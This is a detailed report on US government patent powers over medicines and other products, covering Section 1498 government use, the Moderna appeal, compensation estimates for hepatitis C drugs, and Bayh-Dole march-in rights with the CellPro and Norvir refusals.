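Under Section 1498 the patent owner can claim compensation from the government, but a use covered by the government's free licence is not infringement, so the owner gets nothing for it. Around the start of October 2026, a court rejected Moderna's argument that such a licence protected it, as Law360's *Northwestern's IP License With Feds Doesn't Protect Moderna* reported. The decision does not bind other courts, but a company that makes a product for the public cannot safely assume that the government's licence covers it just because the government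 is the customer.

Moderna has also raised Section 1498 against Northwestern. In a May 2026 brief, Northwestern University (2026) argued that Moderna could not relitigate a point it had already lost against Arbutus. The university does not seek damages for doses that went directly to government employees. It would lose its relitigation argument if the Federal Circuit reversed the Arbutus ruling, so this part of the case depends largely on that appeal.

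In its pleadings against Northwestern, Moderna also describes some private-market sales as sales to the government, because the federal agency that runs Medicare was involved. Those sales look much more like the splints in *Larson* than the Army's order does. A court could reject Wolson's reading and still find that Section 1498 doesn't cover them.

### What each outcome would mean

The Federal Circuit heard the Arbutus appeal on November 5, 2026. According to Law360's *In Moderna Row, Fed. Circ. Mulls What's 'For The Government'*, the court examined Wolson's decision critically, and one judge repeatedly asked why Moderna's vaccine work wasn't "for the government". The questioning is encouraging for Moderna, but questions at a hearing are weak evidence of how a panel will rule. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

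The table shows how three possible rulings would probably affect a contractor that has the government's consent.

| Purchase | Wolson's reading stands | The government's reading wins | The court reverses only because of the pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products for federal employees to use | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Products the government buys and gives to the public | Not protected | Protected | Protected in a comparable emergency, otherwise uncertain |
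| Products that others buy and the government reimburses | Not protected | Probably not protected, because of *Larson* | Probably not protected |

Suppose the government wants a generic version of an expensive patented drug. If Wolson's reading stands, a manufacturer could supply it for soldiers, much as foreign companies supplied the US military with generics in the 1960s. But the patent owner could sue over tablets meant for the general public and ask for an injunction. It would be unclear whether the manufacturer could supply even veterans' hospitals, because most of their patients are not federal employees and, under *Larson*, medical care counts as a benefit to the patient. Few generic makers would accept such an order without a licence.

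If the government's reading wins, a federal agency could order the generic and hand it out through public clinics, and the patent owner could only claim compensation. But the agency would have to buy the drug itself. Medicare usually reimburses the cost of drugs that patients get from pharmacies and doctors, and a win for Moderna would not bring those sales under Section 1498. To cut Medicare's drug bill this way, the government would have to change how it buys medicines, a much bigger step than adding a consent clause to a contract.

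A ruling based on the pandemic's effects on the government would leave it unclear whether most other medicines count as "for the Government." Cancer does not close government offices or shrink tax revenue as the pandemic did, but a costly cancer drug can cost Medicare billions of dollars. Whether saving that money benefits the government directly enough would be a new question, though a generic maker could cite *Advanced Software*, in which the court counted savings to the Treasury.

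The same distinctions apply outside medicine. A company that supplies translation software for an agency's own staff can rely on Section 1498 under any of these rulings. If the agency buys the same software for every public school, or offers it free to all residents, the company's protection depends on the appeal. Wolson's reading would let the government use patented technology in its own work, but would make Section 1498 a poor way to spread that technology through the wider economy.

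## Medicines under Section 1498: past purchases, threats and compensation

From about 1958 until the early 1970s, federal agencies regularly bought unlicensed copies of patented medicines and relied on Section 1498 to protect the sellers. No agency appears to have done so since. Politicians have asked the government to do it again several times since 2001, for scarce or very expensive drugs, but each time the government refused or the patent owner offered better terms first. Officials have hesitated partly because they don't know how much a court would make the government pay.

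### Cheap antibiotics from Italy

The practice grew out of a 1958 ruling by the Comptroller General, the official who audits federal spending. Until then, companies bidding for a federal contract were supposed to show that they had a legal right to make the goods. Under the ruling, agencies were to ignore possible patent infringement when they compared bids, because Section 1498 already gave the patent owner a remedy. In *A Prescription for Excessive Drug Pricing*, Brennan, Kapczynski and colleagues (2016) used congressional hearings and old procurement decisions to piece together what followed.

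In the most prominent case, the Defense Department bought the antibiotic tetracycline from an Italian company instead of Pfizer, which held the US patent. The Italian price was 72 percent lower. Italy did not grant drug patents at the time, so companies there could copy drugs freely. Pfizer was ready to supply everything the military needed for considerably less than it charged private buyers, and the Italian company had not agreed to cover the government's patent costs. The Comptroller General still upheld the purchase in 1960.

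According to a 1974 book that Brennan and colleagues cite, the Defense Department's medical supply agency bought about fifty drugs this way in one three-year period and saved $21 million. The Veterans Administration, which ran hospitals for former soldiers, also often did this. For nitrofurantoin, the government paid about 26 percent of the patent owner's price for a copy, and later settled the owner's claim for a royalty of 2 percent of the owner's price.

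Most of these disputes ended in settlements, apparently for modest royalties, so they produced no case law on what a drug patent is worth to the government. One company, Carter-Wallace, took its claim to the Court of Claims but lost in 1974 because its patent had turned out to be invalid.

Drug companies lobbied hard against the purchases. In 1961 they persuaded Congress to bar spending foreign-aid money on foreign-made drugs that would infringe a US patent. In 1965 they backed a bill to limit Section 1498 to cases of national security. Officials told Congress that the bill would take away "one of the valuable powers which the Government has to assure fair prices", and it failed.

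Agencies then largely gave up the practice, although the law had not changed. Between 1968 and 1970 the number of drugs the Defense Department's purchasing centre bought abroad fell from five to one, and the Veterans Administration stopped asking for foreign bids. In 1971 the Comptroller General attributed this partly to the risk of lawsuits, since an agency could not know how much it had saved until it knew what it owed the patent owner. A Veterans Administration official had cited worries about quality.

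Brennan and colleagues doubt that lawsuits were the main reason the practice faded, because agencies had faced that risk for years. They suspect the causes were stricter drug regulation, the change from the Johnson to the Nixon administration, and a growing habit of treating patents like ordinary property. Regulation is the most convincing of these, because a 1962 law had made it harder to get generics approved, but the evidence is thin. The last trace of the practice they found is from the late 1970s, when Zenith Laboratories wanted to supply the government with generic diazepam (Valium). Hoffmann-La Roche sued, Zenith raised Section 1498 as a defence, and the two companies settled in 1979 before a court ruled on it.

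### What the old purchases can support

O'Connor objects that people who want cheaper drugs for the public are misreading this history. He says the Defense Department bought the medicines only for internal government use, and that no agency authorized a company to infringe a patent to supply the public, "either generally or through govt services". He suspects that the idea of Section 1498 as a price control comes from a 1942 law that gave agencies temporary power to cut excessive royalties during the war.

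He is right that the purchases did not reach the ordinary market. Brennan and colleagues describe no case in which the government sent unlicensed drugs to pharmacies or let a generic company sell to private patients. Buying antibiotics for soldiers is much more like buying rifle sights for the Army than like supplying Moderna's vaccine to the public.

The Veterans Administration is harder to fit into O'Connor's account. Its patients had left the armed forces, so it was supplying medicines to members of the public through a government service. According to the surviving testimony, the agency often used the practice, but the testimony includes little about what it bought. The purchases show what agencies thought they could do, but they would not bind the Federal Circuit in the Moderna appeal, because no court decided whether those drugs were "for the Government".

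O'Connor's argument about price is weaker. Agencies bought these drugs because they were cheap, and defended the practice to Congress on that basis. Section 1498 cannot control prices across the whole market, but it let the government avoid paying prices it thought too high.

### Ciprofloxacin and later threats

In October 2001, after someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail, the government wanted a large stockpile of the antibiotic ciprofloxacin. The German company Bayer held the patent and said it would need almost two years to make enough. Generic companies estimated that they could do it in three months, but Bayer refused to license them. According to *Who's Afraid of Section 1498?* (Morten and Duan, 2020), the patent lawyer Alfred Engelberg sent Senator Chuck Schumer a memo explaining how the government could buy generics under Section 1498. Days later, Schumer publicly called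 on the government to do so.

The administration first refused. The health secretary, Tommy Thompson, reportedly said that breaking the patent would be illegal, which was wrong if the government was buying the drug for itself. As pressure grew, Thompson threatened to ask Congress for a law that would let the government use the patent without paying Bayer. Bayer then agreed to make far more of the drug and to charge the government $0.95 or less a pill, down from $1.83. The wholesale price was $4.67.

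People who were involved disagree about what persuaded Bayer. Most commentators say Thompson threatened to use Section 1498. Alex Azar, then Thompson's general counsel, later denied this and said Thompson had only told Bayer that he was willing to go to Congress. Bayer's chief executive claimed the negotiation took less than ten minutes and involved no threats. That is hard to believe, since Bayer reported in a financial filing that the US and Canadian governments had considered compulsory licensing.

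Some threat to Bayer's patent probably helped secure the agreement, but it is much less clear that Section 1498 did. A law that removed compensation would have been worse for Bayer than Section 1498, and the government was also a huge customer in the middle of a crisis. O'Connor adds that the dispute was about supply, not price. It began that way, but the agreement also cut the price nearly in half.

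Morten and Duan argue that the episode changed how people saw the statute. Until 2001 it was a routine part of federal purchasing. Bayer's advertising and lobbying, and the administration's first reaction, made it look like an extreme measure.

Schumer tried again in October 2005, when governments feared a bird flu pandemic and the Swiss company Roche could not make enough of the antiviral oseltamivir (Tamiflu). Roche later sublicensed at least nineteen other companies and made price concessions. The Congressional Research Service said only that Section 1498 "may have played a role". In 2006 Representative Dennis Kucinich asked the health department to use the statute for the cancer drug Avastin, also without success, according to a chronology by KEI.

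The next requests were over hepatitis C drugs and concerned only their price. Hepatitis C is a viral infection that can destroy the liver, and as many as 5.2 million Americans had it. In late 2013 Gilead Sciences began selling sofosbuvir, the first of a group of pills that in trials cured more than 95 percent of patients with the most common strain. A twelve-week course cost $84,000. Harvoni, a combination pill that soon became the usual treatment, had a list price of $94,500. Insurers responded by rationing the drugs, and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, treated only 2.4 percent of its infected members in 2014.

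In May 2015 Senator Bernie Sanders asked the Department of Veterans Affairs to use Section 1498 for these drugs. Louisiana considered proposing it in 2017, and 18 members of the House called for it in 2018. The federal government never used the statute for them. KEI, which supports using it for medicines, notes that in all these episodes the agencies objected partly because of the compensation they might owe. KEI thinks supporters often neglect this problem, except Sanders, whose proposed 2015 amendment would have given Veterans Affairs better terms.

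### How a court would set the payment

Section 1498 entitles patent owners to "reasonable and entire compensation" but gives no formula for calculating it. According to Thomson Reuters' summary of a 2014 decision, the preferred method is a reasonable royalty on what the government used, plus damages for the delay in paying it. The court cannot add punitive damages, so an agency that knowingly buys an infringing drug does not risk the triple damages that a private company would.

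The best evidence of a fair royalty is what other companies have paid or what the patent owner has offered to accept. In a case over satellites, the court set the royalty at 1 percent of the cost of the spacecraft after comparing three licences that the patent owner, Hughes Aircraft, had offered. Such evidence is seldom available for medicines, because drug companies rarely license a profitable product to a competitor.

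Without such licences, the court imagines a negotiation between a willing owner and a willing user. One way to estimate the royalty they would agree on comes from *Tektronix v. United States* (1977). The court starts with the infringing supplier's price, subtracts the supplier's costs and a normal profit, and gives the rest to the patent owner. In *Tektronix* this produced a royalty of 4.6 percent, which the court raised to 10 percent after considering other factors. In a 2012 case brought by Honeywell, it produced 4.2 percent, which the court left unchanged.

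Courts can award more to an owner who took the risk of developing the invention. In *Leesona v. United States* (1979), the Marine Corps had withdrawn a preliminary contract with the owner of a battery patent and given the work to a cheaper competitor. The court set the minimum royalty at the owner's development costs plus a reasonable profit, spread over expected sales, and the maximum at the full amount the government had saved by using the competitor. It also said that compensation should reflect the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, and noted that no court had ever awarded the government's whole saving.

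Actual royalties have mostly been between 1 and 10 percent. *Section 1498(A) is Not a Rx to Reduce Drug Prices* (2022), by Susan Braden and Joshua Kresh, lists awards of $7.1 million at 3 percent for a ship design and $55.9 million at 3.5 percent for technology used in postal money orders. None of the awards it lists was for a medicine. Braden, a former chief judge of the Court of Federal Claims, strongly opposes using the statute to cut drug prices.

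A patent owner can win an award at trial and later lose it, as happened in *Liberty Ammunition v. United States*, a case about a lead-free bullet. The trial court awarded the company $15.6 million plus a royalty of 1.4 cents for each future round, according to Fordham IPLJ's *U.S. Loses Multi-Million Dollar Patent Suit* (2015). If the lump sum used the same rate, it covered about 1.1 billion rounds.

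The company lost all of this on appeal because the Federal Circuit held that the trial judge had misread two terms in the patent. FindLaw's *Liberty Ammunition, Inc. v. US* (2016) reports that the company also failed to revive a claim based on a confidentiality agreement, because the Army official who signed it had no authority to do so. Since the appeal was decided on what the patent covered, the 1.4-cent royalty is a weak guide to what another court would award.

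Braden and Kresh say that the Federal Circuit affirmed all four of the damages awards that reached it in 38 years, but their list leaves out *Liberty*. Award amounts can still be challenged. In July 2026 the court partly vacated a $12.7 million award under the copyright part of Section 1498, according to the law firm Wiley's *Federal Circuit Vacates $12.7M Software Infringement Award Against Government* (2026).

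### The cost of treating one hepatitis C patient

Brennan and colleagues calculated what the government would pay for generic Harvoni and compared it with the roughly $45,000 a course that Gilead charged on average after discounts. They estimated that a course cost $100 to manufacture, and generic versions already sold for about $500 in India.

The *Tektronix* method starts from the generic maker's gross profit of $400 a patient. It leaves the maker 10 percent of that, or $40, as a normal profit and gives Gilead the remaining $360. The government would then pay $860 a patient, with $500 going to the generic company and $360 to Gilead. Treating all 5.2 million infected Americans would cost about $4.5 billion, compared with $234 billion at Gilead's discounted price.

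A $360 royalty is 72 percent of the generic's price, far above the usual rates under Section 1498. But it is less than 1 percent of Gilead's price, so the company would consider it absurdly low. The table shows the result under other methods a court might choose. Each total includes $500 for the generic.

| How the court sets the payment | Gilead receives per patient | Government pays per patient |
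|---|---|---|
| 4% of the generic's price, as Canada usually required before 1993 | $20 | $520 |
| 10% of the generic's price | $50 | $550 |
| *Tektronix* method, as Brennan and colleagues apply it | $360 | $860 |
| Development cost, risk and profit, spread over 5.2 million patients | $1,090 to $2,180 | $1,590 to $2,680 |
| 2% of Harvoni's list price, as in the nitrofurantoin settlement | $1,890 | $2,390 |
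| Development cost, risk and profit, spread over 1.5 million patients | $3,770 to $7,540 | $4,270 to $8,040 |
| 10% of Gilead's discounted price | $4,500 | $5,000 |
| Lost profit on every course | $44,900 | $45,400 |

Compensation depends much more on which price the percentage is applied to than on the percentage itself. Ten percent of the generic's price is $50, while ten percent of Gilead's is $4,500. In the satellite and ship cases, the court applied the rate to what the government had spent on the infringing product, which supports using the generic's price. But unlike the generic, those products were not selling for about 1 percent of the patent owner's price, so a judge might well hesitate to apply the same method to a drug.

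The rows on development cost start from about $870 million, roughly what Gilead and Pharmasset, the company that discovered sofosbuvir, spent on research and trials. Brennan and colleagues assume that a drug like this has a 10 to 20 percent chance of success, so they multiply the cost by five to ten to pay for the failures. They then add a 30 percent profit, which gives a total award of $5.65 billion to $11.3 billion. The award per patient is higher if the government treats only the 1.5 million or so people covered by federal programmes and state prisons, because the same sum is spread over fewer people.

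They would not pay Gilead this extra money. By early 2016 the company had sold about $36 billion of its sofosbuvir drugs, more than three times the top of their range, so they argue it had already earned its reward and should get only the $360.

They also leave out the $11.2 billion that Gilead paid to buy Pharmasset in 2012, arguing that counting it would encourage companies to overpay for promising drugs. This is a reasonable policy argument, but a court could see the purchase as a real cost of bringing the drug to market. If the court allowed the full purchase price, Gilead's later spending of about $800 million, and a 30 percent profit on both, the award would be $15.6 billion, or $3,000 a patient over 5.2 million patients. Even with that added, the generic would be far cheaper than Harvoni.

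Basing compensation on lost profits would give a very different result. Braden and Kresh propose multiplying the number of generic courses by the profit margin on the patented drug. Harvoni costs so little to make that almost all of its $45,000 price is profit, so the government would pay slightly more in total than if it had bought from Gilead.

Braden and Kresh rely on a 1997 case in which the Federal Circuit said that patent owners should be able to recover lost profits in at least some suits against the government. But that remark did not decide the case, and Brennan and colleagues found no award of lost profits under the statute since 1930. The method in *Tektronix* starts from a competitor's price, so Braden and Kresh are wrong to say that no case supports basing a royalty on one.

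Even if a court awarded lost profits, the proposed formula would overstate them. It counts every course the generic company sold at $500 as a sale Gilead would have made at $45,000. Suppose an agency can afford to treat 10,000 people with Harvoni but treats 100,000 with the generic. Gilead loses 10,000 sales and about $449 million in profit. Compensating Gilead for that would add $4,490 per patient to the $500 price of the generic, for a total of $4,990. The agency would spend about 11 percent more than it would have spent on Harvoni and treat ten times as many people.

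These figures do not account for drug approval. US law generally bars generic companies from relying on a new drug's trial data for five years. For sofosbuvir that period lasted until December 2018, so a generic bought in 2016 would have needed another route to approval. The government also could have used Section 1498 to supply Medicare and Medicaid patients only if that counted as supply "for the Government", a phrase whose meaning the Moderna appeal may clarify.

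Braden and Kresh point out that competition brought prices down anyway. In 2017 the drug company AbbVie launched an eight-week treatment at about $26,400, and Gilead began selling generic versions of its own drugs the following year. This weakens the case for using the statute against a high launch price that may not last. Still, $26,400 is about thirty times the $860 estimate, and many patients went untreated in the meantime.

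### Would it discourage new drugs?

The industry's main objection is that government use would discourage the development of new drugs. Braden and Kresh cite estimates that a new medicine takes close to ten years and more than $2 billion on average, and that about 90 percent of candidates fail. A few very successful drugs have to pay for the failures. If the government caps what the successes can earn, they argue, investors will put their money into something safer, and treatments for rare diseases will suffer most.

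Brennan and colleagues accept that profits would fall, but argue that compensation can cover the cost of failures and that the government should use the power only when a company has earned far more than it needed to justify the risk. A high price for a rare disease drug may be fair, because the company has few patients to recover its costs from. They also cite a 2015 study that found that when the market for a type of drug grows by 10 percent, companies develop only 2.5 percent more treatments for it.

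That study gives some support to both sides. If the effect works in reverse, cutting the expected market by 10 percent would reduce the number of new treatments by 2.5 percent, a real but fairly small loss. However, the study measured changes in market size, and investors may react more strongly to the fear that a government will step in after a drug succeeds.

The proposed reward may also be less generous than it looks. Brennan and colleagues say a company should be happy to invest $870 million for a 10 percent chance of $11.3 billion. On average, that returns about $1.13 billion, a profit of 30 percent. If the company spent the money at the start and waited ten years, it would earn less than 3 percent a year. But most failed drugs drop out before the expensive final trials, so multiplying the whole cost by ten probably overpays for failure. A court would need much better figures to set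 the right amount.

Investors would also have to trust courts to use a formula that no court has yet applied to a drug. If judges compensated patent holders for development risk, as *Leesona* allows, the loss of investment could be small. If they awarded only a few percent of the generic's price, Braden and Kresh's warning would be much more serious.

Supporters also hope that using the power once would lead other companies to set lower prices, so the government would rarely need it again. For now, companies seem to have little reason to worry about Section 1498. A Senate investigation found that when Gilead chose the launch price of sofosbuvir, it considered the risk of congressional hearings and limits on prescribing. According to Brennan and colleagues, Gilead did not consider that the government might use Section 1498.

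## March-in rights: the grounds and the procedure

March-in rights come from the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 and apply only to inventions made with federal money. A company that gets a licence through them can sell to anyone, whereas Section 1498 applies to any US patent but covers only use for the government.

Under the act, a university or company that makes an invention with federal money can keep the patent. Congress worried that such inventions would go unused unless private companies had a reason to invest in them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pricing and March-In Rights Under the Bayh-Dole Act* (2024). In return for the patent, the recipient must report the invention to the agency that funded the work, apply for patents on time and acknowledge the federal support in the patent. A university must also share its royalties with the inventor and spend the rest, after costs,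 on research or education.

The act applies to "subject inventions", which OpenJurist's *35 U.S.C. § 201* defines as inventions that the recipient conceived or first made to work under a federal funding agreement. If a professor thinks of a new battery before getting a grant but builds the first working one with the grant money, the battery is a subject invention. Congress wrote the act for small businesses and nonprofits, including universities, and an executive order later extended it to companies of any size, as far as the law permits. NIH's *Bayh-Dole Regulations* exclude scholarships and other funding given mainly for education.

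### Three rights the government keeps

People often confuse march-in with two other rights that the government has over subject inventions.

| Right | When the government can use it | Who can then use the invention | What the owner receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free licence | At any time, for any reason | The government and those working on its behalf | Nothing |
| Taking title | When the recipient fails to report the invention, claim the patent or apply for it in time | The government, as the new owner, and anyone it licenses | The act provides no payment |
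| March-in | When one of four grounds applies | The company that gets the licence, which can sell to any customer | Reasonable terms, normally a royalty from that company |

The free licence is valid worldwide, unlike Section 1498. Schouten, Cassedy and Love (2024) report in *KEI Comment 2* that agencies have relied on the licence for research and in purchasing contracts, but that it is unclear whether they have ever used it to buy medicines.

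The government may take title to a patent if the funding recipient misses a deadline, even if the product is already on sale and nobody has complained about it. Under 35 U.S.C. § 202 (*Disposition of rights*), the recipient must report the invention within a reasonable time, decide within two years of that report whether to keep the patent, and then file an application on time. A university that meets every deadline can still face march-in. In August 2025 the Commerce Secretary invoked both powers against Harvard in the same letter.

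Agencies can also reserve more rights before awarding funds. The Energy Department, for example, has used an exception for "exceptional circumstances" to require recipients to give up title on request if they break a promise to manufacture in the United States.

### The four grounds

Under the U.S. Code's *March-in rights* section (35 U.S.C. § 203), the funding agency must find that action is necessary for at least one of these reasons:

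1. The owner has not taken effective steps to achieve "practical application" of the invention in a particular field of use, and is not expected to within a reasonable time.
2. The owner and its licensees are not reasonably satisfying a health or safety need.
3. The owner and its licensees are not reasonably meeting requirements for public use in federal regulations.
4. A company with the exclusive right to use or sell the invention in the United States has broken its agreement to manufacture there, or the owner never obtained that agreement and the agency has not waived it.

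The first ground is slightly looser in the statute than in this list. An agency can act if the owner either has not taken effective steps or is not expected to take them soon.

That ground reflects a fear in Congress, recalled by Senator Birch Bayh, one of the act's two main sponsors, that some companies would license university technologies in order to suppress them. ITIF's *Comments to NIST on Rights to Federally Funded Inventions* (2021) cites his recollection as evidence that march-in was mainly meant to make owners commercialize their inventions.

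Practical application requires that someone is manufacturing the product, practising the process or operating the machine. The conditions must also show that the invention is in use and that, as far as law and regulation allow, its benefits are "available to the public on reasonable terms". None of the four grounds mentions price, so supporters of march-in for expensive drugs rely heavily on that phrase.

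The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the Bayh-Dole regulations, illustrated the grounds with invented cases in a draft guide for agencies, published in its *Request for Information Regarding the Draft Interagency Guidance Framework* (2023). In one case, a company holds an exclusive licence to a university's psoriasis compound. It wins approval for its own psoriasis drug and appears to stop work on the university's compound. A second company then asks for a licence. The first ground could apply if the first company had no good reason to stop, such as poor trial results. It probably would not apply to a start-up that is still developing its 3-D printing technology, even if a large construction company could bring the technology to market faster.

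NIST's example for the second ground is a reflective coating that makes road signs easier to see. Accidents have risen by 27 percent, the manufacturer can't meet demand, and it has licensed only one sign maker. Before marching in, an agency would want evidence that the coating prevents accidents and would ask whether the manufacturer had a realistic plan to produce more.

The third ground could apply if a federal rule in practice forced companies to use a patented device that its owner would not supply. The fourth takes the least judgment to apply, but an owner can avoid it by getting a waiver. To get one, the owner has to show that it made reasonable efforts to find a licensee likely to manufacture in the United States, or that manufacturing there is not commercially feasible.

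### The procedure

Only the agency that funded the invention can march in. It can do so on its own initiative or at anyone's request. Under NIST's draft, the agency should assume that an invention is a subject invention if the recipient reported it as one. Otherwise, officials have to compare the patent and the inventors' publications with the work the grant paid for, and the owner can dispute their conclusion later.

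The regulation 37 CFR 401.6 sets out the next steps (current text in eCFR, *Exercise of march-in rights*). The agency first writes to the recipient to ask for an informal consultation. If it gets no reply within 30 days, it can go ahead. After a consultation, it has 120 days either to open a formal proceeding or to tell the recipient in writing that it will not.

To open a proceeding, the agency sends a notice with the facts it relies on and the fields of use in which it may require a licence. The owner has 30 days to object. If the owner raises a genuine dispute over important facts, the agency must hold a fact-finding process, where the owner can bring a lawyer, present witnesses and question the agency's witnesses. The agency must exclude the public, including potential licensees, from any part about the owner's use of the invention. The company that wants the licence therefore can't hear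 or answer the owner's evidence on that use, which may be the main question.

The head of the agency, or an official acting for them, then decides. They can reject a finding of fact only if it is clearly wrong, and must consider whether march-in fits the aims of the act, which include commercial development and protecting the public against "nonuse or unreasonable use". If there was fact-finding, they must decide within 90 days after it ends, or after any later oral argument. If they miss this deadline, the proceeding ends and the agency can't march in later on the same facts and reasons.

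If everyone takes the full time allowed, these fixed periods add up to 270 days. That does not include the fact-finding, for which the regulation sets no time limit.

### Who gets the licence and when it starts

The agency first orders the owner or its exclusive licensee to grant a licence to a "responsible applicant". If they refuse, the agency grants the licence itself. The act does not define "responsible", but under NIST's draft the agency would consider whether the applicant could bring the product to market. The applicant can be one of the owner's competitors.

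The licence can be non-exclusive, partly exclusive or exclusive. An exclusive licence would conflict with TRIPS, though the United States could argue that the recipient consented to it by accepting federal funding.

The license terms must be "reasonable under the circumstances". Schouten and colleagues point out that the funding agency, not a court, sets the royalty. The act gives no formula, and there is no past award to copy, because no agency had exercised march-in rights when the GAO, Congress's audit office, published *Intellectual Property* (2026). An owner could also claim compensation from the government for a taking. *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause*, by the law firm MBHB, suggests that the government's best reply may be that the recipient accepted these rights as a condition of the funding.

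The recipient, the inventor, a later owner or an exclusive licensee has 60 days after the decision to petition the Court of Federal Claims. The court reviews the agency's record and can uphold, reverse or change the decision, or send it back to the agency. An applicant that the agency turned down is not among the listed petitioners.

The statute suspends the agency's decision during an appeal only under the first and third grounds, so a licence to relieve a health need could start at once. The regulation, however, suspends every decision against the owner until all appeals are over. Schouten and colleagues give only the statutory rule in their comparison of government powers, which makes march-in look faster in a health emergency than it would be under the current regulation.

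An agency that wants to act quickly might argue that the regulation goes further than Congress intended, but no court has interpreted the march-in provisions. Unless NIST changes the regulation, a company that wants to make a scarce medicine will probably have to wait for the courts.

### Missing disclosures, other patents and time

Even an agency that wants to march in may not know which patents it can march in on. GAO has found that some patents involving subject inventions omit the federal support or name the wrong funding agreement. Owners can correct these errors later. Schouten and colleagues report that the owners of a key patent on the cancer drug Gleevec disclosed federal funding 18 years after the patent was granted, when it was too late for march-in. For a patent on the nerve-pain drug Lyrica, the delay was nearly seven years. The patent office publishes corrections as images,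 so a text search can't find them.

An owner that fails to report an invention to the agency can lose its patent, but the act sets no such penalty for leaving the funding statement out of the patent. Schouten and colleagues, whose organisation has filed complaints about missing disclosures, say that agencies rarely take action even when outsiders point out the omissions.

Even a correct funding statement does not prove that march-in rights apply, because the grant may not have contributed to the invention. Some federal money also falls outside the act. During the pandemic, many contracts were "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from the act and often had their own modified march-in clauses.

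A harder problem is that march-in can open up only the subject inventions, and most products are covered by other patents too. GAO describes a study by health department researchers of 63 drug products with at least one patent acknowledging federal support. Fifty of them also had patents that did not. NIST's draft treats this as a reason not to march in, since a new manufacturer would still need permission to use the other patents. A funding agreement can give the agency the power to license the recipient's other inventions, but only if the head of the agency approves it and signs a written justification. To use that power, the agency must find that the licence is necessary to put the funded work into practice.

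Schouten and colleagues think NIST gives up too easily. They note that some patents on a product matter much less than others. When campaigners asked for march-in on the HIV drug Norvir in 2004, four of its five listed patents acknowledged federal funding, and the fifth covered only a formulation. They also argue the government can combine march-in with its free licence and Section 1498. This would work well for government purchases, but not for private-market sales.

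Suppose a company sells a rapid test for a dangerous infection. A university invented the test's chemical coating with a federal grant and gave the company an exclusive licence. The company paid for the other two inventions, a cartridge and an electronic reader, and owns both patents. During an outbreak, hospitals need 100,000 tests a month and the company can make only 40,000. A second manufacturer offers to make the rest.

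| Patent | Tests sold to private hospitals | Tests the Army buys for soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Coating, federally funded, expires January 2034 | March-in licence, with a royalty | Free government licence |
| Reader, privately funded, expires 2036 | The owner must agree | Section 1498, with compensation from the government |
| Cartridge, privately funded, expires 2038 | The owner must agree | Section 1498, with compensation from the government |

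The Army does not need march-in. March-in alone would not be enough for private hospitals, because the company could still sue the second manufacturer over the cartridge and reader. If the manufacturer could design its own versions of those parts, the coating would be the only real obstacle, and a march-in licence would be worth having.

The licence might still arrive too late. If the agency started in January 2027, used all 270 days and spent six months on fact-finding, it would decide in the spring of 2028. With two years of appeals, the licence would start in 2030. If the manufacturer waited until then to build its production line and seek approval for the test, and needed 18 months to do both, it could begin selling in late 2031, nearly five years after the agency first acted. It would have a little over two years of sales before the coating patent expired and anyone could use the coating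 for free.

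## The march-in requests and why agencies refused them

Outsiders have made about a dozen march-in requests to federal agencies since 1980, and GAO reports that the agencies refused them all. Most went to the US health department and concerned the price of a drug or other medical product. The department's research arm, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), explained its main refusals in public letters. No court has interpreted the march-in provisions, so these letters are the best guide to how an agency reads the provisions.

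### CellPro and the stem cell device

In 1984 Curt Civin of Johns Hopkins University published a way to pick stem cells out of bone marrow with an antibody. Doctors can use these cells to rebuild marrow that chemotherapy has destroyed. NIH had funded the research. Hopkins licensed its patents to Becton Dickinson, which passed the rights for treatment to Baxter Healthcare.

A start-up called CellPro built its own separation device from research at another cancer centre. It discussed a licence with Baxter, decided against one, and lost the patent suit that followed. In July 1997 a judge ordered it to pay $7 million in damages, according to BioWorld. The judge also banned sales of the device, but suspended the ban until three months after US regulators approved an alternative made under the Hopkins patents.

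CellPro had petitioned the government that March, with help from former senator Birch Bayh. It argued that Baxter was not bringing the invention into use, and that patients needed CellPro's device because no other had US approval.

NIH's director, Harold Varmus, refused in August. He found in NIH's *Determination in the Case of Petition of CellPro, Inc* that Baxter had achieved practical application through clinical trials, European approval and an application for US approval filed a week before CellPro's petition. He accepted that CellPro's device met a health need while it was the only one on sale, but the court was letting CellPro sell it. CellPro said the payments it would owe Baxter on those sales would ruin it. Varmus relied on the judge's finding that the company had enough cash to last through its appeal, and on Baxter's promise to install its own device free wherever CellPro withdrew.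 He was also "wary" of helping a single company that had passed up a licence.

CellPro went out of business. *Patents and Innovation in Cancer Therapeutics* (Bar-Shalom and Cook-Deegan, 2002) points out that it had won US approval more than two years before Baxter did. Duke Today (2002) reports that Bar-Shalom and Cook-Deegan thought NIH should take more responsibility for how companies commercialize the research it funds. KEI's *Bayh-Dole cases involving royalty free or march-in rights* cites a newspaper report that the device's demise surprised NIH. Varmus's forecast was the weak part of his decision, because having enough cash to appeal did not mean CellPro could survive losing. The harm to patients is harder to judge, because neither company had shown regulators that separating the cells helped people live longer.

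### Norvir and the fivefold price rise

Abbott Laboratories developed the HIV drug ritonavir, sold as Norvir, partly with $3.5 million from NIH, according to HIV Plus (2004). Doctors prescribe it mainly to boost other HIV drugs. In late 2003 Abbott raised the price from $1.71 to $8.57 a day. A group called Essential Inventions, supported by patients and some members of Congress, asked NIH to march in.

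NIH refused in July 2004. Its director, Elias Zerhouni, explained the decision in *In the Case of Norvir Manufactured by Abbott Laboratories, Inc*. He quoted the statutory definition of practical application, including the words "on reasonable terms", but then applied a shorter test from the CellPro decision, which required only that the company made the product and the public could get it. Norvir passed because it had been on sale for eight years. CellPro was a poor precedent for a dispute about price, because Baxter's device had not yet gone on sale in the United States when Varmus applied the test.

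Zerhouni found no unmet health need either, since the only complaint was the cost. He wrote that march-in was "not an appropriate means of controlling prices" and considered price control a matter for Congress. He left complaints about unfair competition to the Federal Trade Commission, but Abbott said the commission did not plan to pursue them, according to aidsmap's *US government will not override Abbott's ritonavir patent*.

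The Advocate (2004) reported that the price rise stayed in place. A lawyer for Essential Inventions told CBS News that companies could now charge "any price whatsoever" for government-funded inventions without risking march-in. That September, NIH gave much the same reasons for refusing a request over Pfizer's glaucoma drug Xalatan, which cost more in the United States than in Canada or Europe.

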